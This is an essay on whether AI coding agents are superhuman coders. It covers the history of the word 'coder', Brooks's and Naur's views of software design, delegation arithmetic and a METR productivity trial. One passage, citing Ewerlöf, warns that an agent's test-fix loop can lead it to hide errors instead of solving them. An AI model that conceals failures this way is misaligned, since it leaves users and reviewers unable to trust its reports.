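# Whether AI coding agents are superhuman coders: definitions, evidence and tests

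## The disagreement and the background it needs

An AI coding agent is a large language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can read files, edit code, run programs and react to the results. The best-known examples are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Such agents now write most of the code at the leading AI companies, and people who use them every day disagree about whether they are superhuman coders, which roughly means that they outdo human programmers. Some of the disagreement is about what the agents can do, but a good deal of it is about what a coder is.

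In the last week of December 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI and former head of AI at Tesla, wrote on X that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer" (Business Today, 2025). He thought he could be ten times as powerful if he learned to combine the past year's tools, and he blamed his failure to do so on a lack of skill. Yet in an October interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he had accused the industry of pretending that agents were amazing when their output was "slop". He had just finished nanochat, about 8,000 lines of code that cover every step of building a small ChatGPT clone. He preferred autocomplete for this work because agents had been no net help. The agents kept trying to use a standard component for synchronising work across eight processors, although he had deliberately written his own.

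Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code and runs it at Anthropic, replied to the December post that he felt the same way most weeks. He gave the example of a memory leak, a fault that makes a program hold on to memory it no longer needs. Cherny began hunting for it by hand with the usual diagnostic tools. A colleague simply asked Claude to take a snapshot of the memory and look for things that should not be there, and Claude found the fault at the first attempt. On December 27 Cherny gave totals, which the developer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) reproduced: 259 pull requests in thirty days, with 40,000 lines added and 38,000 removed, and Claude Code had written every line. (A pull request is a proposed change to a shared body of code, which its author submits for review before anyone merges it.)

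That averages roughly 150 added lines per pull request, but many may have been much smaller. *Are We In A Coding Overhang?*, the forum post that collected these statements, cites another Anthropic employee's comment that such changes can be bug fixes of a few lines. It also notes that Cherny had an incentive, since he was promoting his own product, which Anthropic sells. He was also an expert user working on the program he knew best, which is about as favourable a setting as an agent could get.

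Under the post, one reader concluded that "we already have super human coders". The reader argued that if a co-founder of OpenAI and the creator of Claude Code have a model do their programming, the model must be the better coder, because being better means finishing production-ready code sooner. Another commenter made a narrower claim. After spending a few hours working out design documents with Claude, this person left it alone with long lists of tasks and estimated that it did weeks of coding in a few hours. The commenter concluded that the agent was already superhuman at "pure coding tasks" and that its shortcomings were in software architecture. This claim treats a coder as someone who turns a specification into working code.

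A software engineer who used Claude Code daily disagreed. The engineer typed perhaps 1% of the lines by hand but still had to steer the agent. This meant telling it which architecture to use (how to divide the program into its large parts) and which abstractions (the reusable concepts on which the rest of the code relies), and stepping in when it took a shortcut instead of solving a problem at its root. The engineer proposed that a superhuman coder will exist once an agent can produce, without this steering, pull requests that would pass review on a competent team. Under this test, coding includes software design as well as writing code.

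The two camps agree on nearly everything that was visible on their screens. Following a single request through an agent helps show where they disagree.

### One request, from prompt to pull request

Suppose a visitor to a hotel-booking site searches for "Zurich" and does not find the hotels listed under "Zürich". A programmer opens a coding agent in the folder that holds the site's code and asks it in one sentence to make the search ignore accents.

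Before that sentence reaches the model, the harness, which is the software around the model, adds a system prompt (standing instructions, sometimes hundreds of lines long) and a description of the available tools. According to Willison, in *How coding agents work*, most agents have a dozen or more tools, and the most powerful of them execute code or run commands in the computer's terminal. The model only produces text, so to use a tool it writes a tool call, which is a short piece of text in an agreed format. Here, the call might contain a command that looks through every file for the code behind the search box. The harness recognises the format, runs the command and adds the output to the conversation. It then sends the whole conversation back to the model, which retains nothing from one call to the next. This cycle repeats until the model stops making tool calls. A crude version of the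 loop takes only a few dozen lines of code, but a good one takes much more work.

The agent spends the first few turns reading. It finds the function that compares the visitor's text with the hotel names, then opens the file that contains it and the other files that use it. It edits the function to remove accents from both texts before comparing them. Next it runs the test suite, a collection of small programs that each feed the code a known input and check the output. One test fails. The results page prints the matching letters in bold, and for a search for "kreuz" the bold type in Weißes Kreuz now starts one letter too late, because the agent's edit turned "ß" into "ss" and made the name longer. The agent reads the error message, repairs the highlighting, adds a new test for "Zurich" and runs the suite again. Every test passes. The site now has working code, in the sense that the code runs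 and passes the checks set for it.

An autocomplete tool cannot run a program, see it fail and repair it. In *Designing agentic loops*, Willison (2025) describes agents as "brute force tools for finding solutions to coding problems". The description fits because an agent can keep trying if it has a clear goal and a way to check whether it has met it.

The agent then writes a summary of the change and opens a pull request. In code review, another programmer reads the changed lines and accepts them, rejects them or asks for revisions. The reviewer of the hotel search notices that the new function strips the accents from all 40,000 hotel names every time anybody searches. The site could do that once and store the result. Both versions pass every test, but the reviewer asks for the second because it is better. The agent makes the change in a minute or two, and the reviewer merges it. The readers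 in December 2025 disagreed about whether "coding" includes judgments like this one.

Review is a serious part of the work. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed 718 firms as they adopted AI coding tools at different times, and compared changes in firms that had adopted them with changes in firms that had not yet. Agents raised coding productivity, but reviews took longer and drew more comments, a larger share of changes needed revision, and the gains did not fully carry through to the amount of software the firms produced.

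A benchmark replaces the reviewer with a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule, usually an automatic one, so that anyone can compare models on the same work. SWE-bench Verified, for example, consists of real problems from open-source projects, and a solution counts if the project's tests pass. Three leading models scored between 76% and 78% on it in November 2025, according to their developers. The evaluation group METR also measures how long tasks take people. It pays skilled professionals to do its tasks, times them, and fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the time a task takes a person. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its predicted chance of success is 50%. METR also reports an 80% horizon.

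METR acknowledges in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its tasks are self-contained, with clear criteria that a program can check, and that the people who do them start without prior context, as a new hire would. Most paid programming is messier. The hotel search would make a decent benchmark task up to the point where the tests pass, but the reviewer's objection would not affect the score unless the tests also measured speed.

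### How far agents have come since

The exchange took place weeks after coding agents had improved sharply. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on November 24, 2025, and OpenAI released its GPT-5.1 models the same month. Willison (2026) recalls in *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months* that until then he had to correct Claude Code so often that it did not clearly save him time. With Opus 4.5, the default result was generally right. In February 2026, Karpathy said that agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since", though with a number of caveats. Fowler (2026) points out in *November Inflection* that the Christmas break gave busy people a couple of weeks to try the new models. That may partly explain why so many programmers changed their minds at once, but the tools had also improved.

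Opus 4.5 is now a year old, so a complaint about it is not evidence about the agents of December 2026. Willison counts two further jumps since then. The first came in June with Claude Fable 5, which could work its way to a defined goal if it had the right tools. The second showed in game development during the autumn, when he told Claude Opus 5.5 that a strategy game it was building for him was not fun enough. It spent twelve hours play-testing new features and rebalancing the game, which he then found deeply entertaining. He writes that the newest Claude model, Fable 5.2, can build any software that a person can imagine and clearly describe. That is one enthusiast's experience, but the use of agents has also grown. They started more than 40% of all pull requests on GitHub, the largest site for hosting code, in September 2026, up from 17% in March (Rojas, 2026, *GitHub's own data shows coding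 agents opened 110 million pull requests*).

Progress has been uneven. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at the company still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. In November, OpenAI published success rates for work that agents did on their own, as reported in Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs and completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The weakest of these results was in programming, where agents failed at 75% of the harder coding jobs on inference, the software that runs a finished model for its users.

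METR's latest measurements show another weakness in the models. The group extended its task suite in November, partly because the old one could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, and added tasks that call for judgement. Progress on automatically checkable tasks was still exponential, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

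### Why forecasters care about the answer

Patel gave the reason in passing in the October interview, saying that in the main story people tell about a rapid rise to superintelligence, AI automates AI engineering and research. Much of that research is writing code to try out ideas. If agents take over the coding, researchers can test more ideas and build better models, which then make better agents. Forecasters therefore often treat the full automation of coding as the step after which AI research speeds up. *AI 2027* calls its version of that step the "superhuman coder".

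AI development has already sped up somewhat, with people still directing it. METR spent months examining Anthropic from the inside and concluded that the company's AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, and that AI probably accounted for most of the increase. The estimate is uncertain, with a wide range of about 1.3 to 3 times, as relayed in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

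In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) used that doubling to estimate how much researchers' labour had sped up. (She works at METR but took no part in the study.) Capabilities depend on computing power and better algorithms. If only algorithmic progress sped up, it must have become perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model that gives the two equal weight, progress grows with the square root of labour, so labour must have sped up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. She raises the estimate to about ten times because each new improvement is harder to find than the last. The model is crude, and she says that a substantially higher or lower figure is plausible.

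Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, interprets the evidence the opposite way. He compared the forecasts with the length of tasks that agents complete inside OpenAI at an 80% success rate. Extrapolations from METR's benchmark overshot OpenAI's figure by a factor of 33, and the original *AI 2027* scenario overshot it by a factor of 111. Some overshoot is expected, because benchmark tasks come with a clear specification and an automatic check, and work inside a company often has neither, but the size of the gap is surprising.

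A forecaster who expects "automated coding" to speed up research therefore has to decide what the automated coder must be able to do. If it only has to turn clear specifications into working code, today's agents are close, and by some accounts already good enough. If it also has to choose the design and notice when the specification is wrong, the forecast date depends on abilities that the usual benchmarks barely measure.

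## "Coder" as one who writes code and "coder" as one who builds software

In the narrow sense, a coder turns a settled specification into working code. A specification is settled if it answers every question about the program that the person ordering it would care about. In the broad sense, a coder does everything a software engineer does to produce a program and keep it useful. This work starts with finding out what people want from the program and continues for as long as anyone uses it.

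The work falls roughly into seven tasks. The table shows how much of each task belongs to each sense of "coder", with examples from the hotel-booking site where an agent made the search ignore accents.

| Task | Example | Narrow sense | Broad sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements: finding out what the program should do | Asking whether "Zuerich" should also find "Zürich" | No | Yes |
| Architecture: dividing the program into its large parts | Making search a separate program with its own database | No | Yes |
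| Abstractions: choosing the concepts that the code reuses | Giving every hotel name a display form and a search form | No | Yes |
| Implementation: writing the code | Writing the function that removes accents | Yes | Yes |
| Debugging: finding and repairing faults | Repairing the bold type in Weißes Kreuz | Where the code departs from the specification | Yes |
| Review: judging a change before it goes in | Objecting that every search strips the accents from 40,000 names | Only checking the change against the specification | Yes |
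| Maintenance: changing the program as its surroundings change | Adapting the search for Japanese hotel names | Only changes that somebody else has specified | Yes |

Debugging already blurs the boundary between writing code and building software. The agent repaired the bold type because an old test failed, and that test specified part of what the software should do. Without it, somebody would have had to notice that the bold type was misplaced and decide that it mattered, which is part of building software.

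Boris Cherny seems to have had the narrow sense in mind when he said in a talk that coding is "largely solved", at least for the kind of programming he does. In his workflow, Claude writes all the code and reviews every pull request, and people still check for safety and quality. According to Arcplane's *Coding is solved?*, a company blog post that quotes him, a credible draft of a change that used to take an afternoon now arrives within minutes, but the team may then spend hours or days deciding whether it was the right change to make.

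People who code for a living often want their job to be building software, not just writing code. Vredenburgh and Wong's *Will AI replace coders* (2026) reports on interviews with coders who wanted to resolve trade-offs and use their judgement, and who worried about becoming "babysitters" who only validate an AI's output. These interviews are weak evidence about what "coder" means, because most people would rather describe their work by its most interesting part. But they help explain why the claim that agents have surpassed coders annoys so many coders.

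### Where the narrow coder came from

In June 1945, the leaders of the ENIAC project hired six women who had been calculating artillery tables for the US Army by hand. The women were to set up ENIAC, the first general-purpose electronic computer, to do the same calculations. Today people often call them the first programmers, but at the time they were called "coders". Ensmenger (2012), in *Women Were First Computer Programmers*, explains that the word suggested rote transcription. Male scientists and engineers would supply the mathematics, and the coders would put it into a form the machine could follow, by plugging in cables and setting switches.

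Goldstine and von Neumann (1948) turned this division of labour into a method in *Planning and Coding of Problems for an Electronic Computing Instrument*. They published the work in parts from 1947 on, and it remained the main programming textbook into the early 1950s. Ensmenger (2010), in *Making Programming Masculine*, counts six steps in their method. A "planner", usually the scientist who needed the answer, stated the problem mathematically, chose an algorithm, worked out the precision, scaled the numbers to fit the machine, and traced how the machine would jump from one instruction to another during the run. The coder did only the last step, "static coding", which meant writing out the instructions. Ensmenger calls this a split between "head-work" and "hand-work".

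The word "coding" was ambiguous from the start. *The Myth of the Coder* (Bullynck and De Mol, 2023) divides the same method into four stages and quotes Goldstine and von Neumann, who wrote that "the coding proper can begin" as soon as the mathematics is done. Coding therefore included drawing the flow diagram, which lays out the program's loops and branches, as well as translating the diagram into instructions.

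One of the worked problems in the 1948 volume shows how hard it was to separate planning from coding. The task is to find the area under a curve from evenly spaced values, using Simpson's formula, which adds the values with weights of 1, 4, 2, 4 and so on. A program can take the values in groups of three, or singly, multiplying each by its weight. Goldstine and von Neumann estimate that groups of three would save about 20% in both memory and time, but they choose single values to demonstrate a programming technique. They then draw a flow diagram with eleven boxes and turn it into 35 instructions, departing from the diagram in ways that required a coder to understand the plan well enough to change it. They keep an intermediate result in the machine's arithmetic unit and store it later than the diagram shows, and they find that one of the boxes needs no instructions.

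On ENIAC the division soon broke down. According to Ensmenger, the coders often had to go back to the numerical analysis before they could finish their part, and some scientists ended up leaving them all six steps. They came to know the hardware so well that they could trace a fault almost to the individual vacuum tube. One of them, Betty Holberton, persuaded a dismissive von Neumann that the machine needed a stop instruction. The slow memory of later computers made a clean split even harder. To get any speed out of a rotating memory drum, a programmer had to arrange the instructions so that each passed the reading head just when the machine needed it. If an engineer had planned a program without considering the drum, it would have run slowly.

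Bullynck and De Mol doubt that the separate job of coder was ever common. They accept that planning and coding are different activities and that ENIAC's users tried dividing them in 1948 with some success. But a representative of UNIVAC, which built one of the first commercial computers, said that the company did not distinguish between programmers and coders. At a conference at MIT in 1954, only 8 of more than 50 participants said that their groups made the distinction. In 1959, the US Department of Labor listed thirteen data-processing occupations, none of which was a coder who turns flow charts into instructions.

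Grace Hopper and her team seem to have helped preserve the idea of the coder as a separate worker. Three trade magazine articles they wrote in 1955 contain 60% of all the mentions of a "coder" that Bullynck and De Mol found for 1954 to 1960. Hopper ran UNIVAC's automatic programming department and was promoting what we now call compilers, programs that translate a more readable language into machine instructions. She presented the coder's work as "the first human operation to be replaced by the computer itself", but admitted that nobody had ever drawn a clear line between programmers and coders. Bullynck and De Mol conclude that the distinction helped her sell the product, and they see the same kind of salesmanship in today's promises about AI. Their suspicion is fair, because a company that sells automatic coding has a reason to define coding as the part its product can do.

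Hopper was right about the part she had defined, though. In *The Education of a Computer*, she predicted that a good library of ready-made routines would cut programming from weeks to hours, but that the mathematician would still have to do the mathematics. Compilers did take over the translation into machine instructions. Because people no longer did that work, "coding" came to mean writing in the higher-level language that the compiler accepts.

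UNIVAC's *FLOW-MATIC Programming System* (1958) promised accountants and managers that they could use the computer without knowing detailed coding, if they had "familiarity with the desired system, and the ability to describe it". Willison set almost the same condition for Claude Fable 5.2 in 2026. In 1958, however, describing the system meant spelling out every step in a restricted form of English, which was still programming. An agent accepts an ordinary sentence and works out the steps itself, so much more of the broader job of building software now happens after the user has described the system.

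The US government treats programmers and software developers as separate occupations. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Computer Programmers*, programmers turn the designs of software developers and engineers into instructions that a computer can follow. The bureau's *Software Developers* still describes developers as drawing flow charts for programmers, much as the planners of 1947 did. There were about 121,200 programmers in 2024, with a median wage of $98,670. The median for developers, which includes testers and quality analysts, was $131,450. The bureau expects the number of programmers to fall by 6% by 2034, partly because companies will automate repetitive programming and partly because developers will take over some of the more skilled tasks. It also notes that the duties overlap in some businesses, where programmers design programs too.

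The narrow coder is a real category in the statistics, but it has never described most people who write code. The category can still be useful for judging machines, because an agent could be a narrow coder even if hardly any human is one, provided that someone can separate writing code from designing software.

### Whether writing code can come apart from design

Fred Brooks, who had managed development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, made the best-known case for separating writing code from building software in *No Silver Bullet* (1986). He argued that software has two kinds of difficulty, essential and accidental. Essential difficulty is working out the concepts that make up the program, meaning its data, its algorithms and how they depend on one another. Accidental difficulty is expressing those concepts in a programming language and getting them to run on a machine. Brooks thought that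 high-level languages and better tools had already removed much of the accidental difficulty, and that most of what remained was essential.

His conclusion rests on arithmetic. If a share *a* of all the effort is accidental, a tool that eliminates it makes the whole job faster by a factor of 1/(1 − *a*). With *a* at one half, the job goes twice as fast. A tenfold gain would require *a* to be nine tenths, and Brooks did not believe it was close to that. On this view, a narrow coder can be extremely fast and still leave most of the work to somebody else. The shortfall in firms' output that Chen and Stratton found is at least consistent with this.

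However, Brooks's limit applies only to a tool that does none of the essential work, so it doesn't apply to an agent that proposes the data model as well as the code. Although the two kinds of difficulty are distinct, reducing the effort of coding can also make design easier, even if people do all the designing. A team that cannot choose between three designs on paper can have an agent build all three, then compare the results. Brooks recommended quick prototypes to find out what customers want.

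Brooks's distinction also suggests that a designer could finish the concepts and hand them over. The computer scientist Peter Naur had seen such a handover go wrong. In *Programming as Theory Building*, Naur (1985) describes a good compiler written by a group he calls A. Group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language on a different computer. Group B received the full program text, the documentation, extensive written discussion of the design, and personal advice from group A. Even so, in several major cases group B proposed additions that ignored what the structure could already do, although the documentation covered this at length. These patches would have destroyed the simplicity of the design. Group A saw this immediately and proposed simple solutions within the structure. Other programmers later took over the compiler without group A's guidance. After about ten years the original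 structure was still visible, but shapeless additions had made it ineffective.

Naur concludes that the main product of programming is a theory in the programmers' heads, and that the program text is a by-product. He takes "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who held that a person with a theory of an activity can do it intelligently and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer who has the theory of a program can say which part of the world each part of the code deals with and why the code is the way it is, and can see how a requested change resembles what the program already does. Naur writes that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up, although it may go on running. He considers it strictly impossible to rebuild the theory from the documentation alone, and would rather let a new team start afresh.

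The narrow sense of "coder", one who writes code, has a serious problem. Naur points out that programmers can usually make a given change in many ways that are all correct, if correctness only concerns what the program does. Some extend the program's structure, and others are patches stuck onto it. A narrow coder who lacks what Naur calls the "theory" of the program, an understanding of how it works and why, could meet every specification for years and still leave behind a program that nobody can change.

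A coding agent looks like an extreme case of group B. It starts each new session with the program text, the documentation and whatever notes the harness supplies, and it usually has no member of group A to ask. But Naur's cases show only that good documentation was not enough for particular groups of people, which is a much weaker claim than his view that nobody could conceivably write the theory down. Barn and Clark object that it must be possible to state such theories independently of the program. In *Holding A Theory*, the blogger codepoetics recalls hoping at first that Naur meant that the program bears out the theory in its own structure. If it does, a careful reader can recover at least part of the theory from the code.

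Naur argues for the stronger claim on the grounds that programming depends on recognising similarities that no set of rules can capture, just as no rules capture what makes two faces alike. In 1985 this seemed to rule out machines, but language models learn similarities from examples without anyone writing down the rules, so the lack of rules no longer implies that only people can recognise them. Ryle's notion is also about what somebody can do, so one can test an agent for it. One could ask the agent why each part of a program is there, then request a change that has a natural place in the structure and see where the agent puts it.

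Jack Reeves, a C++ programmer, denied that there was anything to hand over. In *What Is Software Design?* (1992), he noted that other engineers produce a design, which is a set of documents complete enough for a factory to build the product. He argued that only the source code is that complete in a software project, because programmers still have to make many decisions after reading diagrams and specifications. The compiler then does the building at almost no cost. In his view, writing code is therefore designing, and so are testing and debugging, which engineers in other fields would call checking and refining a design.

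If Reeves is right, a specification that leaves a coder nothing to decide is already a program, and a coder who works from it does the job of a compiler. Compilers have been superhuman at that job since the 1950s, but nobody in the present dispute means this by "superhuman coder".

Still, Reeves's argument shows only that every coder makes some design decisions, not that all of them matter equally. Naming a variable inside one function is a design decision in his sense, and so is choosing whether to store a hotel's prices in one database or three, but only the choice of databases will trouble the company in five years. So the definition of a settled specification refers to what the person ordering the program would care about, and the narrow coder may decide everything else. This distinction works well enough for an accent-proof search box, where a page of text can cover what matters. It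 works badly for a large program with a long life, because the owner will one day care about structural matters that no one thought to specify.

### Code as a by-product

In *Coding is NOT solved*, Ewerlöf (2026) makes much of the same argument about AI agents. He is a software engineer who builds with AI tools, and he calls code "a side artifact of reaching clarity". He writes that creating code has become much cheaper, but that maintenance, reliability, security and the ability to serve many users account for most of the cost of software in production. He credits the agents' success to their feedback loop, but warns that the loop can lead them to hide errors instead of solving them. He also argues that nobody can be responsible for what they do not understand. An AI cannot suffer a fine or a prison sentence, so a person has to answer for the software and therefore needs to understand it.

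He allows four exceptions where nobody strictly has to read the code: personal software, a prototype that shows an idea is feasible, throwaway automation whose results are easy to check, and software built to cause harm. For all other software, the time a team should spend understanding its code depends on how much risk it can tolerate. A hospital or a bank can tolerate little. A mistake also does more harm if it reaches many users, spreads to other systems or goes unnoticed for long.

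The reply is that people can know what a program does without reading it, if agents test it systematically enough. Programmers already rely on compilers without reading the machine instructions they produce. Suppose an agent has rewritten the part of the hotel site that handles payments. It can write a test for every stated requirement, then generate a million random bookings and check that certain rules always hold, such as that no refund exceeds the original payment. It can also run the old and new versions on last month's bookings and examine every difference, while another agent looks for ways to break the new one. Few human teams test this thoroughly, because it is tedious and expensive.

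The comparison with compilers is weaker than it looks, because a compiler's input has an exact meaning that determines whether the output is right, while a one-sentence request does not. If an agent misunderstands the request and then writes both the code and the tests, the code may pass every test and still be wrong. Random testing can find violations of a rule, but only if somebody has thought of the rule. Running the old and new versions side by side helps only where the old behaviour was what people wanted.

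Tests of behaviour also miss the damage that Naur described, at least at first. But good structure has measurable effects, so one could test a program's design without reading its code. One could give fresh agents twenty later changes to make and record how long they take and how often they break something. They should do worse on a program full of patches.

Ewerlöf's point about responsibility also concerns the owner of the software more than the coder. An airline's directors answer for aircraft that they could not repair, and they rely on inspections and on other people's understanding. An agent may write better code than a person even though nobody can punish it. Ewerlöf's point about clarity still holds, because someone has to work out what the program should do in the cases that matter before tests can check it. But this thinking need not happen while reading code, and Ewerlöf's argument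 does not show that only a person could do it.

### One line, fifty decisions

Suppose the owner of the hotel site types one line: "Let guests cancel a booking online." An engineer who thinks about it for an afternoon might list fifty decisions the line leaves open. How late can a guest cancel, and is the refund full? If the guest paid in another currency, which exchange rate applies to the refund? Can a guest cancel one room out of three? Does the room go back on sale at once, or only after the hotel confirms? Can the person who made the booking cancel it if someone else is staying? What happens to the airport taxi included in the booking? The list would also include details as small as the wording of the confirmation email and the name of the new database column.

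Suppose existing code settles twenty of the fifty choices, such as how the site sends email and stores dates. The owner would never notice another fifteen. The remaining fifteen affect guests, hotels or money, and the owner would care about all of them.

A narrow coder cannot implement the line and leave these fifteen decisions open, because a running program does something in every case. Suppose guests can cancel free of charge until the day before arrival. A guest in Tokyo cancels a room in Zurich at half past midnight on the day of arrival, Tokyo time, when it is still the previous afternoon in Zurich. The site will either charge this guest or not. If the owner never said which time zone counts, whoever wrote the code decided it, perhaps unknowingly, by calling a date function without considering time zones. For each of the fifteen decisions, the coder must either get an answer from the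 owner or make a design choice.

A coder who copies a rule from elsewhere is still making a choice. The site may already have a policy for cancellations by telephone, and reusing it may well be sensible, but a coder who does so has judged that the two situations are similar in the sense Naur had in mind.

Choosing which questions to ask the owner is requirements work, the first row of the broad job, even though asking looks like a way to remain a narrow coder. O*NET OnLine's *Computer Programmers*, from the US government's list of what people in each occupation do, describes programmers as working from other people's specifications, but it also lists consulting managers and engineers "to clarify program intent, identify problems, and suggest changes" as one of their tasks. A coder with no skill at choosing questions could only ask everything or refuse to start, and an owner who receives fifty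 questions in response to one line will probably answer the first six and tell the coder to use common sense for the rest. To ask only the fifteen that matter, the coder has to see that clocks differ between Tokyo and Zurich and that the owner would care about this, but wouldn't need to be asked what to name the database column.

Guessing also takes skill, because even a small error rate adds up over many questions. If an agent finds an acceptable answer to each of the fifteen questions 95% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it gets all fifteen right in only 46% of attempts. It does better if it asks about the few questions it is least sure about.

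The length of a prompt therefore affects what a success or failure is evidence of. The commenter who called Claude superhuman at "pure coding tasks" had first settled much of the specification in design documents, so their experience is evidence about the narrow sense. An agent that receives only the line about cancellations and satisfies the owner has done much of the broad job. If the owner is unhappy because the site charged the guest in Tokyo, that counts against the agent as a builder of software, but it isn't evidence that the agent would have failed with a specification that stated which clock to use.

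## Whether producing working code faster makes a better coder

When one reader of *Are We In A Coding Overhang?* declared that superhuman coders already existed, someone objected that an AI can help you finish sooner even if it is worse than you at coding. Written out in full, the reader's argument has four premises:

- Expert engineers delegate their coding to agents because they get production-ready code sooner that way.
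- They judge this correctly.
- The agent's code is no worse than the code they would have written.
- Whoever produces equally good code sooner is the better coder.

Nobody had timed Karpathy or Cherny with and without an agent. The evidence was their choice to delegate, which shows only that they believed it was faster, and the argument depends on that belief being true. The reader admitted that Cherny might get more done in the long run by writing the code himself, or might have missed faults in the agent's code. But the reader treated producing working code faster as part of the definition of a better coder, and the other commenters attacked that definition.

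### The editor's rename command

One of them asked whether an editor that does a large automated refactor is better at coding than the person using it. Refactoring means changing how code is organised without changing what it does, and programming editors have commands for the common cases. Suppose the team wants to rename the hotel site's findHotel function to searchHotels, and the name occurs 400 times in 90 files. The editor finds the occurrences that refer to this function, rather than to something else with the same name, and changes them in about a second. A person would need most of an afternoon and would probably miss a few. The editor produces code at least as good, thousands of times faster, but hardly anyone would call it the better coder.

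An agent, unlike the editor, can handle open-ended requests. The editor can perform only the operations its makers programmed, and a person has to choose the operation and say where to apply it. An agent can start from "make the search ignore accents" and find out which functions to change. This difference answers the objection, but only by changing the premise, because speed at one operation no longer counts. To be the better coder, an agent has to produce equally good code sooner across the range of requests that coders receive, including those nobody foresaw.

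The amended premise is much more plausible than the original but harder to satisfy. An engineer who delegates only the jobs that suit an agent learns little about how well it would do the others. Cherny's month of pull requests is better evidence than most on this point because he delegated everything, though only on one program.

A defender could also accept that the editor is better than people at renaming, just as compilers are better at translating, and argue that an agent is better at thousands of such jobs. If the list grows long enough, there is little left for a human coder to be better at. But what remains may still be important, such as deciding that findHotel was a bad name, which somebody did without the rename command.

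### Delegating to a worse coder

People often hand work to someone who does it less well. Suppose an engineer writes a feature in 240 minutes and leaves one defect, while an agent writes it in 10 minutes and leaves three. Each defect takes 30 minutes to find and repair, and the engineer spends 30 minutes reviewing the agent's code. The total is 240 + 30 = 270 minutes if the engineer writes the feature and 10 + 30 + 3 × 30 = 130 minutes if the agent does. The engineer should delegate, even though the agent's code has three times as many defects.

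The answer depends on how long each defect takes to deal with. If each takes *d* minutes, the engineer's total is 240 + *d* and the agent's is 40 + 3*d*, which are equal when *d* is 100. A fault in the search box may well take less time than that. A fault in the code that charges guests' cards could take a working day of refunds and apologies, or 480 minutes, and then the engineer needs 720 minutes in all and the agent 1,480. The agent's skill is the same in both cases, but delegating saves time only when each defect takes less than 100 minutes.

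Delegating can make sense even when the agent is slower. If the agent takes eight hours overnight and leaves the same three defects, the engineer spends two hours of attention instead of four and a half. So an engineer's decision to delegate is evidence about the value of the engineer's time, but it can't establish that the agent writes better code, or even writes it faster.

Defenders of the argument have two good answers. The first is that the example includes review time for the agent's code but not for the engineer's, and few teams would skip that review. Adding it widens the gap to 300 minutes against 130, but the agent's code still has more defects. A better answer is that the agent stopped too early. It finished after 10 minutes, when the engineer still had 230 to go, and it could have spent some of that time fixing its own mistakes. One commenter in the December exchange reported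 that telling Claude Code to review its own work significantly improves the result, and suggested asking it to build something security-sensitive and then to break it. Suppose two more rounds of 10 minutes each fix two of the agent's three defects. The agent would then have produced equally good code in 30 minutes, compared with the engineer's 240, and the premise about speed would fully apply.

This seems right for defects that a test or a second reading can expose. A fair comparison holds either quality or time constant, and judging an agent by its first draft does neither. But extra rounds help less if the agent misunderstood the request, since its checks will probably be based on the same misunderstanding. Whether an agent can use its speed to improve quality therefore depends on the kind of defect. The example doesn't show whether it can, because it counts all defects alike.

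### The engineer and the agent together

Another commenter pointed out that a "centaur", a human-AI team, can be superhuman even if the AI alone is not. The premises compare an engineer using an agent to the same engineer working without one, but the conclusion compares the agent to the engineer.

Suppose an engineer would need 240 minutes for each of ten requests, or 2,400 minutes in total. An agent spends 10 minutes on each and gets six right. If the engineer reviews every result for 30 minutes and spends another hour fixing each of the four failures, the two together need 640 minutes. That is nearly four times as fast as the engineer alone, and no human could keep up with it. Without the engineer, the agent would finish all ten changes in 100 minutes, but four would be unacceptable and nobody would know which ones.

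One reply is that the person's share of the work keeps shrinking, so the team's speed is increasingly the agent's speed. The objection would no longer apply if the agent got all ten right and the engineer's review never changed anything. But the engineer in the example still puts in nine of the original forty hours, and whether the software works depends on what the engineer does in that time.

Almost every field study of AI and programming measures people and AI tools working together. The researchers compare people who have the tools with people who don't, or the same people before and after they get them. Such studies can test whether engineers get code sooner by delegating, whether they know it, and whether the code gets worse. They can't show what the agent would have done on its own.

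### Developers who felt faster and were slower

The best-known test of whether engineers judge their own speed correctly used models that are now many generations old. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran it for METR between February and June 2025 and reported it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They recruited 16 developers who had worked for an average of five years on large, mature open-source projects, which averaged 1.1 million lines of code. The developers listed 246 real tasks that they wanted to do, which took two hours on average. For each task, a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI. If so, they could use any tool they liked, or none. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

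The researchers measured the change in completion time:

*S* = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI forbidden) − 1

A negative *S* means that AI saved time. The developers predicted −24% before they started and estimated −20% afterwards. The measured value was +19%, with a 95% confidence interval from +2% to +39%. A task that would have taken two hours without AI took about 2 hours 23 minutes with it, though the developers believed it had taken 1 hour 36 minutes. Experts in economics had predicted −39%, and experts in machine learning −38%.

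The developers' forecasts of how long each task would take correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.59 without AI, 0.64 with it), but the developers misjudged the effect of the tool. Screen recordings give some idea why. With AI, developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, reading the output and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. They also lost more time on the tasks they knew best, where help from a tool unfamiliar with the code is least useful.

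The extra time doesn't seem to have improved the code, since the pull requests were of similar quality in both conditions. An expert in this trial who argued from speed would have sincerely believed a false premise. That is a good reason to distrust anyone's unmeasured impression of their own speed, including those Karpathy and Cherny reported in December.

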